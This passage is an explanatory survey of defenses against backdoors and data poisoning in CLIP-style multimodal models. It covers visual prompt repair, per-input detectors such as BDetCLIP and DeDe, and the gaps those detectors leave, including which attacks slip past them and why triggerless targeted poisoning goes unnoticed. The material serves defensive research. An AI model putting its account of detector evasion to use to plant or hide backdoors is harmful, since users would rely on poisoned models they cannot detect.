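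*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) describes a method closer to PAR but meant for users with few clean examples. The method trains small additions to the image encoder's input, called visual prompts. One loss pushes the encoder's features away from the original ones at several layers, and a second keeps the model accurate on the user's own labeled task. The idea is that CLIP responds to too many details in an image, including triggers, and should encode only those that help with the task. The repaired model may therefore be less useful for other tasks.

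### Checking each input

A user who can't repair the model can still try to stop triggered inputs. BDetCLIP compares how well an image matches a true description of its predicted class with how well it matches a contrasting one. An ordinary dog photo should match the true description clearly better. If a trigger determines the image's embedding, the difference should be smaller. BadCLIP might be harder to catch this way because it places triggered images near real photos of bananas, which show the normal difference.

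BackdoorIDS (2026) also detects triggered inputs at the time of use. PurMM (2026) instead tries to make the input safe by suppressing visual tokens that receive abnormal attention, before they can determine an assistant's answer. Like BYE, which also relies on attention, it seems better suited to a small patch than to a faint picture over the whole image, and it can't remove a trigger word from the user's question. If the question is about a small object, that object may also attract unusual attention, so suppressing it could cause a wrong answer.

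*DeDe* (2024) trains a decoder to rebuild an image from its embedding. If a trigger makes the encoder embed a dog photo as a truck, the rebuilt image should differ from the input. The paper reports high accuracy against a range of attacks. When Jin and colleagues tested DeDe on their own attack, it distinguished triggered images from clean ones hardly better than chance and rejected 79% to 89% of clean inputs.

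### Poison without a trigger

Most of these checks miss targeted poisoning because it uses no trigger. Suppose a CLIP model has learned to classify one photo of a dog as a basketball. DECREE searches for a patch that makes all images look alike to the encoder, and no such patch exists for this model. Checking the input for suspicious patterns to remove doesn't help either, because the photo is unaltered. Feng et al. and Wang et al. both limit their methods to fixed triggers that work on any input.

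Poison aimed at a whole concept can be easier to notice because it affects ordinary requests. A user who suspects that an assistant confuses two politicians, or that a generator draws cats for "dog", can test it. But testing works only for concepts the user thinks to check, and it won't reveal poison that makes a model misclassify one particular photo.

Fine-tuning could help even when nobody knows what the poison does, since CleanCLIP and PAR don't require knowing the trigger. But the main experiments on both methods used only backdoors, so it is unclear how much clean data would be needed to remove other kinds of poison, or whether fine-tuning would erase a single memorized image.
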